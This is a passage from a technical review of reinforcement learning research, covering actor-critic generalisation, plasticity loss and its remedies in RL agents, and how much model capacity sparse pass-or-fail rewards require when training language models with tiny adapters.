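An actor does not have to fit bootstrapped values, so it might avoid some of these effects. Lyle and colleagues trained agents on just 10 levels of each Procgen game, using two methods. In PPO, the actor and critic shared most of their network. In DAAC, which Raileanu and Fergus (2021) introduced in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, they had separate networks. DAAC's critic had the highest update rank early in training in every game, though the actors' update ranks sometimes overtook it later. In several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner, keeping the critic's gradients out of the actor gave the actor a much lower update rank early in training.

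The actor's and critic's update ranks are not fully comparable. Each entry in the actor's update matrix is the size of a change in action probabilities, which is never negative, and this alone may lower the measured rank. It is also unclear whether bootstrapping explains the critic's high update rank. Lyle and colleagues describe the DAAC critic as learning from TD gradients, but Raileanu and Fergus describe its target as the full discounted return, which involves no bootstrapping.

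Raileanu and Fergus offer another explanation, which is that a critic may need to recognise individual levels to predict their values accurately. They compare two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game that gives 10 points for reaching a goal to the right. The opening screens show the same arrangement of character, platform and bombs against different backgrounds, and in both the character should move right. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the opening screens would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1. The critic can't tell how long a level is from the arrangement of objects, so it can predict both values correctly only by recognising the level, for instance by its background. If the actor shares the critic's features, the actor may also come to depend on the background.

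Their measurements support the part about the critic. In one Ninja level, the value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line from start to finish, as if they were based on the number of steps remaining, while those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. In a separate test with 200 to 10,000 training levels, agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately but scored better on new levels. Training on more levels could cause both changes, so this does not show that accurate values harm the actor.

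Separating the policy and value networks is the better test, but separation alone fails. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier experiments by Cobbe and colleagues in which agents with two separate networks learned much less, and in many games made no progress even on the training levels. The policy gradient is noisy and often close to zero, so an actor that learns from images benefits from an additional signal.

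DAAC provides this signal by also training the actor's network to predict the advantage, which depends less than the value on how much of the level remains. In Ninja, the advantage of moving right is similar whether the goal is 24 or 50 steps away. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the actor's features so that another network cannot use them to predict which of two observations from an episode came first. The table shows average scores over all 16 Procgen games after training on 200 levels, with PPO set to 100. Cobbe and colleagues' phasic policy gradient (PPG) also separates the networks, but periodically trains the actor's network to predict values.

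| Method | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC scored lower than PPG in training but higher on held-out levels, as one would expect if it memorised less. IDAAC's further gain is well within the variation between runs. In two further experiments on four of the games, DAAC did worse on held-out levels when the actor's network, still separate, predicted the value instead of the advantage, and when a single network predicted both. More accurate values and less conflict between the two learning rules therefore cannot account for all of DAAC's gain on held-out levels.

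PPG complicates this explanation, since it deliberately puts value information into the actor's network and still generalises far better than PPO. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, helped to clarify the matter by measuring what the features contain. They trained PPO agents on Procgen and compared separate networks with a shared one:

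| Information in the features about | Actor's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level it is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |

Once the actor and critic were separate, the critic's features identified the level more clearly and the actor's less clearly, as Raileanu and Fergus would predict. But the actor's features also contained more information about value than the shared features had. An actor can therefore gain information about value while losing some information about the level.

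Garcin and colleagues argue that the actor and the critic need different features. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor only needs to distinguish situations where it should accept from those where it should reject, but the critic also has to predict how much reward is still to come. The researchers believe that one shared set of features generally can't be optimal for both, however well training goes. They describe this claim as compatible with the earlier explanations but stronger.

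They also found that a separate critic changes which data the agent collects, because its estimates influence the policy's updates. Some of the benefit of separation may therefore come from the different data. Their measurements support Raileanu and Fergus's account of level-specific information, but they did not vary the amount of bootstrapping, so they leave Lyle and colleagues' theory largely untested.

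Value learning does not always hinder generalisation, since it helped the robots of Korniak and colleagues, described earlier, to improve on new tasks.

### Starting again with a fresh network

If early training damages a network's features but leaves its outputs intact, a fresh network could learn from the outputs alone. In this method, called *distillation*, a new "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher". Lyle and colleagues trained students to copy either the action values or the chosen actions of deep Q-networks on four Atari games. Both kinds of student changed their actions less than the teacher when the researchers added noise to the screen or blended two screens. The students that copied actions were the most robust, and matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games.

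On Procgen, students copied the policies of PPO agents using data from the training levels only. Their scores on new levels improved significantly in five games, including BigFish, Climber and BossFight. The paper presents distillation as a consistent improvement, but Lyle is more cautious in the thesis. Lyle reports there that distillation slightly narrowed the generalisation gap in most games, though not in Maze, and had mixed effects in games where the gap was large. Lyle also notes that update rank describes behaviour on the training levels, and that a network may behave differently on levels that look very different.

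The success of distillation does not show that bootstrapping caused the damage, because a student avoids not only bootstrapped targets but also the critic's gradients and the constantly changing data of reinforcement learning. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) found in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that changing data alone were enough to cause lasting harm.

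Researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 2,500 passes through the data. During the first 1,000 passes, they either started with a small part of the data and gradually added the rest, or started with wrong labels and gradually corrected them. In a third version, the wrong labels also changed on every pass. The last 1,500 passes used all the photographs with correct labels. The networks' final training accuracy was almost the same as that of networks trained on unchanging data, but their accuracy on new photographs was significantly lower in all three versions. When a fresh network learned to copy one of these networks' answers to the training photographs, it generalised as well as if the data had never changed.

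Igl and colleagues turned this into a training method called ITER, which repeatedly replaces the agent's network with a fresh student during reinforcement learning. In six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, ITER improved PPO's average score on new levels. In Climber, the score on new levels rose but the score on training levels did not, which suggests that the student had learned better features and not just how to play familiar levels better. All the agents already had a penalty on large weights, so this standard remedy had not prevented the problem. However, ITER's gains may not come entirely from countering the effects of changing data, because earlier studies found that distillation can improve image classifiers even when their data never change.

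Igl and colleagues propose that the damage lasts because networks keep *legacy features*. When the data change, a network tends to reuse its existing features if they work reasonably well, even if better ones are available. An agent that first learns features for recognising a few early situations may later build on them instead of learning more general ones.

They tested this by training classifiers on altered data, then on correct data, and measuring how useful the features were at the end of the first phase. Features that gave about 60% accuracy on the correct task markedly lowered final performance. Features that gave only about 30% did little harm, presumably because the network had to replace them. Networks with these almost useless features still learned to generalise well, so it is unlikely that the damaged networks had lost their ability to learn, for example because many of their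 units were stuck at zero.

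## How sparse rewards and changing targets use up a network's ability to learn

The image classifiers that Igl and colleagues trained on changing data generalised worse, but they could still learn. Other networks lose some of their ability to learn, and after long training they fit new targets less well than a freshly initialised network of the same design would. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle and colleagues describe this decline in agents and find that it is worst in games with sparse rewards. Most later papers call it *plasticity loss*.

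### Testing whether a network can still learn

To test target-fitting capacity, the researchers take a network with its current weights and pick a random function f. They train the network to output f(x) for each input x, stop after a fixed number of steps, and measure the remaining error:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x))^2\right]$$

Here $g_{\theta'}$ is the network after this extra training. C is an error, although the paper calls it a capacity, so a lower value means the network learns better. C also depends on the kind of target and the length of training, so results from different set-ups are not comparable.

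The targets used to test a network's ability to learn must be independent of its current outputs. In a game with almost no rewards, a network stuck at zero would fit its own TD targets immediately, because they are also close to zero, but it would still be unable to learn from a reward when one arrived.

Lyle and colleagues first ran the test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. They trained a network to predict the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network. They then replaced the second network with a new random one and continued training the first network from its current weights, repeating this for 30 targets in all. Small networks ended with a larger error on later targets than on early ones, while networks with about a million parameters became better at fitting new targets.

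Networks need to be larger when the targets are harder. In one version of the experiment, the researchers scrambled the targets so that similar images no longer had similar values, and the network could only memorise them. Some of the larger networks that had coped with the easier targets then also got worse over time. All of these results were measured on the training images, so they do not show whether the networks generalised.

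An agent usually gets new targets before it has finished fitting the old ones, so it might not be affected in the same way. To test this, Lyle and colleagues saved copies of three kinds of Atari agent during training, then trained each copy to fit random targets for screens the agent had recently seen. The agents were an ordinary deep Q-network; QR-DQN, which predicts the whole distribution of returns through many separate outputs; and Rainbow, which combines several improvements to Q-learning. After 10,000 to 50,000 steps of extra training (the paper gives both figures), later copies had a modestly larger error than earlier ones in most games.

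### Feature rank

This test is slow because it trains a network many times. Feature rank is faster to compute. The last hidden layer turns each observation into a list of numbers, called features, and the output layer takes a weighted sum of them. If Φ is the table of features for a sample of n states, with one row per state, the feature rank is the number of singular values of $\Phi/\sqrt{n}$ above a small threshold, here 0.01.

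The table below gives three possible sets of features for two states, A and B. The last column lists the output weights the network would need if the agent discovered that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.

| Features of A | Features of B | Singular values | Feature rank | Output weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.71 and 0.71 | 2 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1.01) | 1.42 and 0.004 | 1 | 101 and −100 |
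| (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 0.007 and 0.007 | 0 | 100 and 0 |

The right output weights exist for all three rows, but plain gradient descent on the output layer alone learns the difference between A and B about 40,000 times more slowly in the second row than in the first, and 10,000 times more slowly in the third. The earlier layers could learn to separate the states again, but that also takes time.

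Lyle and colleagues compared Pong, where one side or the other keeps scoring and the agent receives frequent rewards, with Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to get past obstacles and reach a key before it scores. Feature rank was higher in Pong, and it fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards. Several agents suffered feature collapse in those games, and QR-DQN's was the most dramatic. Asking an agent to predict random made-up rewards as a side task kept its feature rank up and improved its score in Montezuma's Revenge, but the side task can hurt performance in complex games with frequent rewards.

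### How a long run of zero rewards erases the features

Until an agent finds a reward, its TD target is zero plus its own estimate for the next state, which is also close to zero. The network therefore trains for millions of steps to output values near zero for every screen. It can do so by shrinking its output weights, its features, or both.

Lyle and colleagues work out what happens to the features in a simplified network with a very large number of outputs. All the outputs learn the same TD targets, and their weights are random and fixed. If every reward is zero, the features at time t are

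$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I - \gamma P)}\,\Phi_0$$

TD errors in a table of values shrink by the same rule, so the features also lose their sharp patterns first. In the earlier example with two alternating states, the two states' features at time 5 keep 95% of what they have in common but only 0.005% of their difference. The states become almost indistinguishable (second row of the table) long before the features shrink to zero (third row).

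The number of outputs matters because each one pushes the features towards zero only along the direction of its own weights, so a network with one output can keep its features in the other directions. QR-DQN has many outputs, all learning to predict zero, which may explain why it collapsed most. The formula is only a guide, because training a real network also changes the output weights and takes larger steps. Networks with *ReLU* units have a further problem. These units output zero whenever their input is negative, so a unit whose input becomes negative for every observation has zero gradient and may never recover.

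Suppose the agent now stumbles on a reward. If its features are almost the same everywhere, the update raises the value of nearly every state, so the agent still does not know which way to go. If they are close to zero, the update to the output layer changes hardly anything. The agent returns to acting more or less at random, and thousands of further zero-reward updates can wipe out what little it learned. (Zeros also carry little information, which is a separate problem and the subject of the next section.)

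In one run of a version of Pong without the penalty for conceding a point, the agent happened to score no points during its initial random play, and its features collapsed. It was stuck for several million frames before its feature rank suddenly rose, and it solved the game soon afterwards.

None of the agents with collapsed features made progress, so Lyle and colleagues call a sufficiently high feature rank necessary for learning. They do not call it sufficient, because an agent that separates states perfectly may still explore badly or reward the wrong actions. In the games where Rainbow stayed below human level, it mostly scored less than half the human average when its feature rank was low, and tended to score more when the rank was high. A high rank may also be partly a result of progress, because finding rewards gives the network different values to predict, which raises its feature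 rank.

### Holding some outputs to their initial values

The remedy that Lyle and colleagues propose is better evidence of cause and effect. Initial feature regularisation, or InFeR, adds a few extra outputs $g_i$ on top of the last hidden layer and trains them to keep giving the answers they gave before training began:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InFeR}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(g_i(x;\theta) - \beta\, g_i(x;\theta_0)\right)^2\right]$$

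The main experiments used k = 10 extra outputs, with the factor β set to 100 because a fresh network's outputs are very small. The targets for these outputs have no meaning in the game, but they differ from one screen to the next, so the network cannot fit them if its features are the same for every screen. InFeR gives the agent no new information about its environment and does not change how it explores, so any improvement must start with its effect on the network.

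On the digit images, InFeR almost eliminated the decline. Across 57 Atari games it improved Rainbow's results overall, mostly in games where Rainbow had been well below human level. The most striking case was again Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent using double DQN, a common variant of Q-learning, never scored with simple random exploration. With InFeR and the same exploration, the agent overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million of 200 million frames. Part of the game's difficulty was evidently that networks could not use the rewards they found, although researchers had regarded it as a test of exploration.

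InFeR also slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids and James Bond. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this harm, and sometimes reversed it, so the extra task had probably been using capacity that the smaller network needed. Giving the output layer the features of a fixed random network instead of using InFeR did not help, so InFeR must work by changing how the earlier layers learn, not by supplying the output layer with extra random features.

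### Why dense rewards cause the opposite failure

Frequent rewards prevent feature collapse but can cause the opposite problem, the high update rank that Lyle and colleagues found in deep Q-networks. The table compares the two failures.

| | Sparse rewards | Dense rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early targets | Close to zero everywhere | Very different for neighbouring states |
| Features | States become hard to tell apart | States become easy to tell apart |
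| Effect of an update for one state | Spreads to most other states | Stays close to that state |
| Likely result | No progress even in training | Good training score, poor generalisation |
| Measure that detects it | Low feature rank | High update rank |

Feature rank depends on the last hidden layer's outputs, while update rank also depends on how the other layers and the optimiser respond to a training step.

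Target-fitting capacity can get worse in both cases. In some experiments, a network's feature rank and its error on random targets both rose, which seems contradictory if both measure the ability to learn. Lyle's thesis links the two through interference. The random targets come from another neural network, so they are similar for similar screens. A network that updates each state separately cannot use this similarity, so it has a larger error after a fixed amount of training. It might still do well on targets with no structure. Lyle concludes that feature rank is probably a better measure of a network's inductive bias than of its capacity, although it does detect extreme collapse with little computation.

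An agent with collapsed features separates states too little, while one that memorises separates them too much, so a remedy for one failure could make the other worse. InFeR's Atari results do not show whether it helps or harms generalisation, because the agents played the same games in training and testing.

### Losing rank by reusing data

Features can also lose rank when rewards are frequent, if the agent trains on the same data too many times. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly different measure called *effective rank*, the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to at least 99% of the total. For the three rows of the earlier table, it would be 2, 1 and 2, so it does not detect when all the features shrink together.

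In one study, deep Q-networks trained on fixed recordings of Atari games had 512 features, but often ended up using only 20 to 100 independent directions, a number called the rank. Scores generally fell as the rank did, and a recording four times as large did not prevent the fall in rank. Agents that played the game themselves lost rank sooner and scored worse if they made more updates for every step of play.

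Two controls suggest that bootstrapping is the cause. The rank still fell when the researchers restarted the network from fresh weights before each round of fitting, so the fall did not require damage carried over in the weights from earlier rounds. The rank did not collapse when they trained the network on actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets.

Their theory treats Q-learning as a series of rounds, in each of which the network learns from the values it produced in the round before. A network that trains only briefly in each round reproduces some patterns well and others badly. In a simple case, a pattern's strength after k rounds is proportional to

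$$1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^{k-1}$$

where s, between 0 and 1, is the share that survives one round. After one round, every pattern has a strength of 1. After many, a pattern with s = 0.95 reaches 20 and one with s = 0.2 only 1.25, so a few patterns come to dominate.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that bootstrapping makes a network treat states separately. The claims may apply to different stages, since sharp differences dominate the first targets, while the loss of rank builds up over many rounds of training on the same data. The two groups also took different measurements, one of the features and the other of the updates.

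### Units that stop responding

Many of the missing directions may come from units that have become inactive or nearly so. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score each unit by dividing its average activity by the average for its layer. They call a unit dormant if its score is at or below a threshold. In deep Q-networks on Atari games, the share of units with a score of exactly zero rose steadily during training. Units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant.

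Changing targets seem to be the main reason units go dormant. In an image classifier, the number of dormant units fell during training on fixed labels but jumped each time the labels were reshuffled. An agent learning from a fixed recording still gained dormant units, so changing observations were not essential. With fixed random targets instead of moving ones, the agent's number of dormant units fell.

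Removing dormant units did not lower an agent's score, because they contribute nothing to what the network currently does. The harm therefore shows only when the network has to learn something else. When a network with many dormant units was trained to copy a better agent, it got worse as training went on, while a freshly initialised network kept improving.

ReDo, a remedy for dormant units, regularly gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. This lets a completely silent unit start learning again without immediately changing the network's output. On 17 Atari games, ordinary deep Q-networks did much worse when they made more updates per step of play, but those with ReDo benefited from the extra updates.

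### The search for a single cause

Later work has not settled on one cause. *AltNet (2025)*, which proposes another way of resetting networks, describes the precise cause as unknown. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that many measures correlate with the loss of plasticity, but that its causal mechanisms remain unclear. They studied agents that add random variation to continuous actions and found that the amount of variation significantly affects how much plasticity the agents lose.

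In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that networks lose their ability to learn for two reasons. One is a loss of rank, similar to the loss of feature rank, in the table of how updates for one input affect the network's outputs for the others. If that table loses rank, gradient descent can no longer make some changes to the network's outputs.

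The other cause is that new experience carries less and less weight. If an agent stores all its past episodes, the newest makes up a tenth of the data after 10 episodes and a thousandth after 1,000. A network that already fits the older data starts its next round of training with a gradient of only

$$\frac{1}{k} \times \text{(gradient from the newest episode)}$$

after k episodes, plus a term for the change in its bootstrapped targets. Wu and colleagues get the pure 1/k decline by considering the last step of an episode, where there is no next state and so no second term. Elsewhere, moving targets can keep the gradient larger. Agents that discard old data would also escape part of the decline. Drawing recent experiences more often improved several kinds of agent on Atari games and simulated robots, but this fits other explanations too, since recent data also describe the current policy better.

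Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise and found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, the main problem was the instability of TD learning, so an agent that stops improving has not necessarily lost the ability to learn. The speed of change may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually than when they change abruptly, as they do in most experiments.

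Evidence from language models suggests that inactive units and large weights may not fully explain why networks lose the ability to learn. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each. After each cycle through the languages, they tested how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models, which had between 5 million and 314 million parameters (not counting word embeddings), eventually learned it more slowly, though the changes were small. The smallest model declined after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. In their fitted curve, doubling a model's size makes the decline start about 1.8 times later.

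Of three models examined closely, the one that declined most gained no more inactive units after the fifth cycle but kept getting worse. In another, the weights shrank for several cycles while learning deteriorated. Three models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also declined, so abrupt changes in the data cannot be the only cause. Size may protect agents less than it protects these models. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning (2025)* found clear plasticity loss in large dense networks, but much less in sparse ones.

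### Whether restoring the ability to learn improves generalisation

A network that regains the ability to learn might still memorise instead of generalising. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning (2025)* therefore separates *trainability*, the ability to improve on current data, from *generalisability*, the ability to do well on new data, and calls the relationship between them unsettled.

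Juliani and Ash (2024) provide the most useful evidence on agents, in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because they scored training and held-out levels separately. They trained their agents with PPO, an *on-policy* method, which learns only from data collected by the current policy. The main task was a small maze game with good and bad jewels, and training had ten rounds. In one condition, each round replaced the 100 training levels with 100 new ones. In a second, each round added 100 levels to the existing ones, and in a third, each round shuffled the pixels.

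When levels were replaced, agents that kept their weights did worse in later rounds than agents that started each round from scratch. This is surprising because all the levels came from the same generator, so earlier practice should have helped. When levels were added, earlier training improved the agents' performance on the training levels, but they generalised worse than agents that started from scratch on the same levels.

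Juliani and Ash then tried a range of remedies. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the activity within each layer, fixed the decline on training levels but had inconsistent effects on held-out ones. With shuffled pixels, agents that used it did worse on held-out levels than agents with no remedy.

Another method, *soft shrink and perturb*, worked better on both. After every update, it replaces the weights x with

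$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,x + \beta\,x_{\text{init}}$$

where $x_{\text{init}}$ is a fresh set of random weights and β is one millionth. A single step changes almost nothing, but over a million steps about 63% of any old weight would fade if training did not renew it. Combined with layer normalisation, this gave the best results overall, and the pattern in CoinRun was broadly similar. Several remedies designed for Q-learning did not reliably help PPO.

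Their statistics also suggest that the two abilities depend on different things. Among five measurements considered together, the sizes of the weights and gradients predicted performance on training levels, while only the number of dead units predicted performance on held-out levels. These are correlations across different remedies, so they do not show that dead units cause poor generalisation.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) address generalisation directly in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, starting from *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later learns the general rule. They argue that a network moves from memorisation to generalisation when its features change substantially, and that this requires updates that are large relative to its weights. As the weights grow, an update of the same size has less effect. With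 the optimisers that most agents use, doubling the size of the weights roughly halves the *effective learning rate*.

Their method keeps the weights at their original size and temporarily raises the learning rate. On an arithmetic task, a network that had memorised its examples learned the general rule after the learning rate rose, even when the rise came several hundred thousand steps into training. They also used this method to train image classifiers on 10% or 50% of the CIFAR-10 photographs before adding the rest. This kind of start did lasting harm in Igl and colleagues' experiments, but these classifiers were as accurate on new photographs as classifiers trained on all the data from the start. The number of dead units poorly predicted which networks would generalise badly.

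The results in Atari games were more mixed. For Rainbow agents that made few updates per step of play, repeatedly raising the learning rate led to about the same final scores as lowering it once. With more updates, the repeated raises helped in several games but made learning unstable in others, including Seaquest. Agents did much better when the researchers stopped raising the rate after 40 million frames and kept it low from then on. All of these scores come from the games the agents trained on, so the improvement in generalisation is established only for the classifiers and the arithmetic task.

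Language models can face a similar problem when they move from one kind of training to another. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models with too much supervised training on example answers often improved little in later reinforcement learning, and attributes this to lost plasticity. Its remedy moves the weights partway back towards those of the original model and resets selected units. But long supervised training may also make a model's answers less varied, which would leave reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to choose between even if the network could still learn.

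## How much capacity a sparse reward signal needs

Besides causing feature collapse, a sparse reward gives a network very little information. If an agent receives only a pass or fail at the end of each episode, its network may not need to store much. The best evidence comes from language models, because researchers can limit how much of a pretrained model changes and see whether it still learns.

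They usually do this with a *LoRA adapter*. The weight matrix W of a layer stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices, A and B, whose product adds a correction:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here γ is a fixed scale. The adapter's *rank* is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable weights, compared with almost 17 million in W.

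### One bit per episode

John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines set out the information argument in 2025. The policy gradient from one episode is a product:

$$G = S \times \text{Adv}$$

S is the change in the weights that would make the sampled text more likely, and Adv is the advantage. S depends only on the model and the text it happened to produce, so it contains no information about the unknown reward rule R. Anything the update reveals about R must come from the advantage:

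$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the update carries about R, given everything that happened earlier in training. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, roughly the average number of bits needed to record it. For a pass-or-fail reward, this entropy is at most one bit, whatever the size of the model.

Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems from the MATH data set, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. If each parameter can store 2 bits, a figure from earlier work on how many facts language models can hold, the adapter has room for about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times as much as the rewards could supply.

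The rank-1 adapter learned as well as full training, within the noise, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Thinking Machines predict that the same would hold for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. Its training took 5.3 million episodes, so even in that run the rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

Supervised training can fill an adapter much sooner. Memorising typical text takes about 1 bit per token, so 10,000 worked solutions of 600 tokens each would fill the same rank-1 adapter. In the supervised experiments, low-rank adapters fell behind full training after a while, and those with lower rank fell behind sooner.

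### When an episode carries less than one bit

An episode carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) works this out as 0.54 bits at a success rate of 1 in 8. At 1 in 100 it is only 0.08 bits, and an agent that never succeeds gets none.

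Many training methods lose some of even this information. They sample a group of attempts at each problem and calculate each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, if every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of 1 in 100 and groups of eight, this happens about 92% of the time.

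A more detailed reward raises the limit. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model drew boxes around objects in photographs and received a reward based on how well each box overlapped the object. When the researchers reduced this reward to pass or fail, the model did as well as before on the most lenient test but worse on stricter ones. Extra attempts did not help, because a barely acceptable box earned the same reward as a nearly perfect one.

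Thinking Machines point out that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients. An agent that learns to predict its next observation gets information from every step, even if the reward is always zero.

### What a correct example is worth

Researchers disagree about how much more information supervised training supplies than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines estimate that the difference grows with the number of tokens. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) summarises Ahmad Beirami's objection that a correct example carries log₂(1/α) bits regardless of its length, where α is the probability that a random attempt would succeed. For α = 1/1,000, that is about 10 bits.

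Trial and error can supply the same information, but more slowly. At that success rate, each attempt provides about 0.011 bits, and a success takes 1,000 attempts on average. Those 1,000 attempts together provide about 11 bits, roughly as much as the single example.

Beirami's estimate counts the information an example gives about how to succeed, while the larger estimate counts the information a network must store to reproduce the example word for word. Ordinary supervised training pushes the network towards word-for-word storage because its loss covers every token, including wording that doesn't affect the answer.

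Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, suggest that reinforcement learning therefore needs less capacity. Over many attempts, the features that matter correlate with reward, and the rest average out. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes a similar argument, which its author labels speculative. The author also notes that supervised training on a model's own successful attempts usually helps less than reinforcement learning, although it provides a signal at every token.

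### Training thirteen parameters

Even a rank-1 adapter has millions of parameters, so Morris and colleagues designed a smaller one, TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + v_1 M_1 + v_2 M_2 + \dots + v_u M_u$$

Each $M_i$ is a fixed matrix that randomly combines the strongest directions of the frozen matrix W. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which set the strength of each fixed change. Many layers can share the same numbers, so the whole model may have just a handful of trainable parameters.

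They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the 7,500 GSM8K problems, and tested it on others from the same set:

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each take up 208 bits, which is far too little to store the answers to 7,500 problems. The model therefore cannot have learned a list of answers from this training.

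The size of the gain is uncertain, though. The paper's text gives the 7B model's starting score as 76%, but its results table gives 88.2%, rising to 91.8% after 13 parameters were trained. By the table's figures, the gain is 3.6 points instead of 15, and supervised training with 13 parameters made the model worse. The table's starting scores come from an earlier paper, so a difference in prompting or scoring may explain the discrepancy.

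The results on six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K, are more convincing. The average score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 for full training. The starting and full-training scores also come from the earlier paper.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do as well as Qwen, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues say Qwen may be unusually efficient because it saw similar problems during pretraining, which would fit the memorised MATH-500 answers mentioned earlier. They also suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and mainly learned a different style, such as writing longer solutions. All their experiments were on mathematics.

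Another weakness of the supervised comparison is that the models learned from solutions they had not written. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a TinyLoRA student on its own answers, using a stronger teacher's probabilities for every token. The student's training reward was 10% higher than with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. A dense signal can therefore work in a tiny adapter, and the extra capacity that supervised training needs probably goes to imitating text the model would not have written.

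### When a small update guarantees generalisation

Zhu and colleagues used these tiny adapters to prove that a trained model generalises. Suppose a file of C bits is enough to describe the change to a pretrained model, and the model has m training problems with n sampled answers to each. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on new problems from the same source is no lower than its training accuracy minus

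$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

A short file can encode only a limited number of different updates, so it is unlikely that any of them would do well on a large training set by luck.

Their mathematics data set had 456,285 problems, and they sampled 64 answers to each problem they scored. With δ = 0.05, an update of 5,000 bits would give a penalty of about 7 percentage points. An update of 6 million bits would give a penalty of more than 200 points, so the formula would guarantee nothing. Ordinary LoRA adapters, even at rank 1, were too large for a useful guarantee on the same model.

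With TinyLoRA, the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries was 6–11% below the measured accuracy, but above the original model's in all four. The teacher had been trained by reinforcement learning with a much larger adapter, so the result shows that a small update can hold most of the improvement, but not that training on reward alone would produce such an update. The proof also requires the pretrained model to be independent of the training problems, which would not be true if the model had already seen them.

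### What each kind of training stores

What a network stores has to be measured separately from the limit on information from reward. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured it directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, first training adapters on random strings to find their capacity. On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were trainable. Rank-1 adapters on larger Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. Thinking Machines' assumption of 2 bits per parameter is therefore reasonable.

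How much an adapter stored also depended on which layers it was in. Adapters of about the same size stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the layers that process each token separately, but only 2.03 in the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. Pretraining made little difference. Once training could rescale the model's outputs, most adapters stored slightly more on a randomly initialised model than on a pretrained one.

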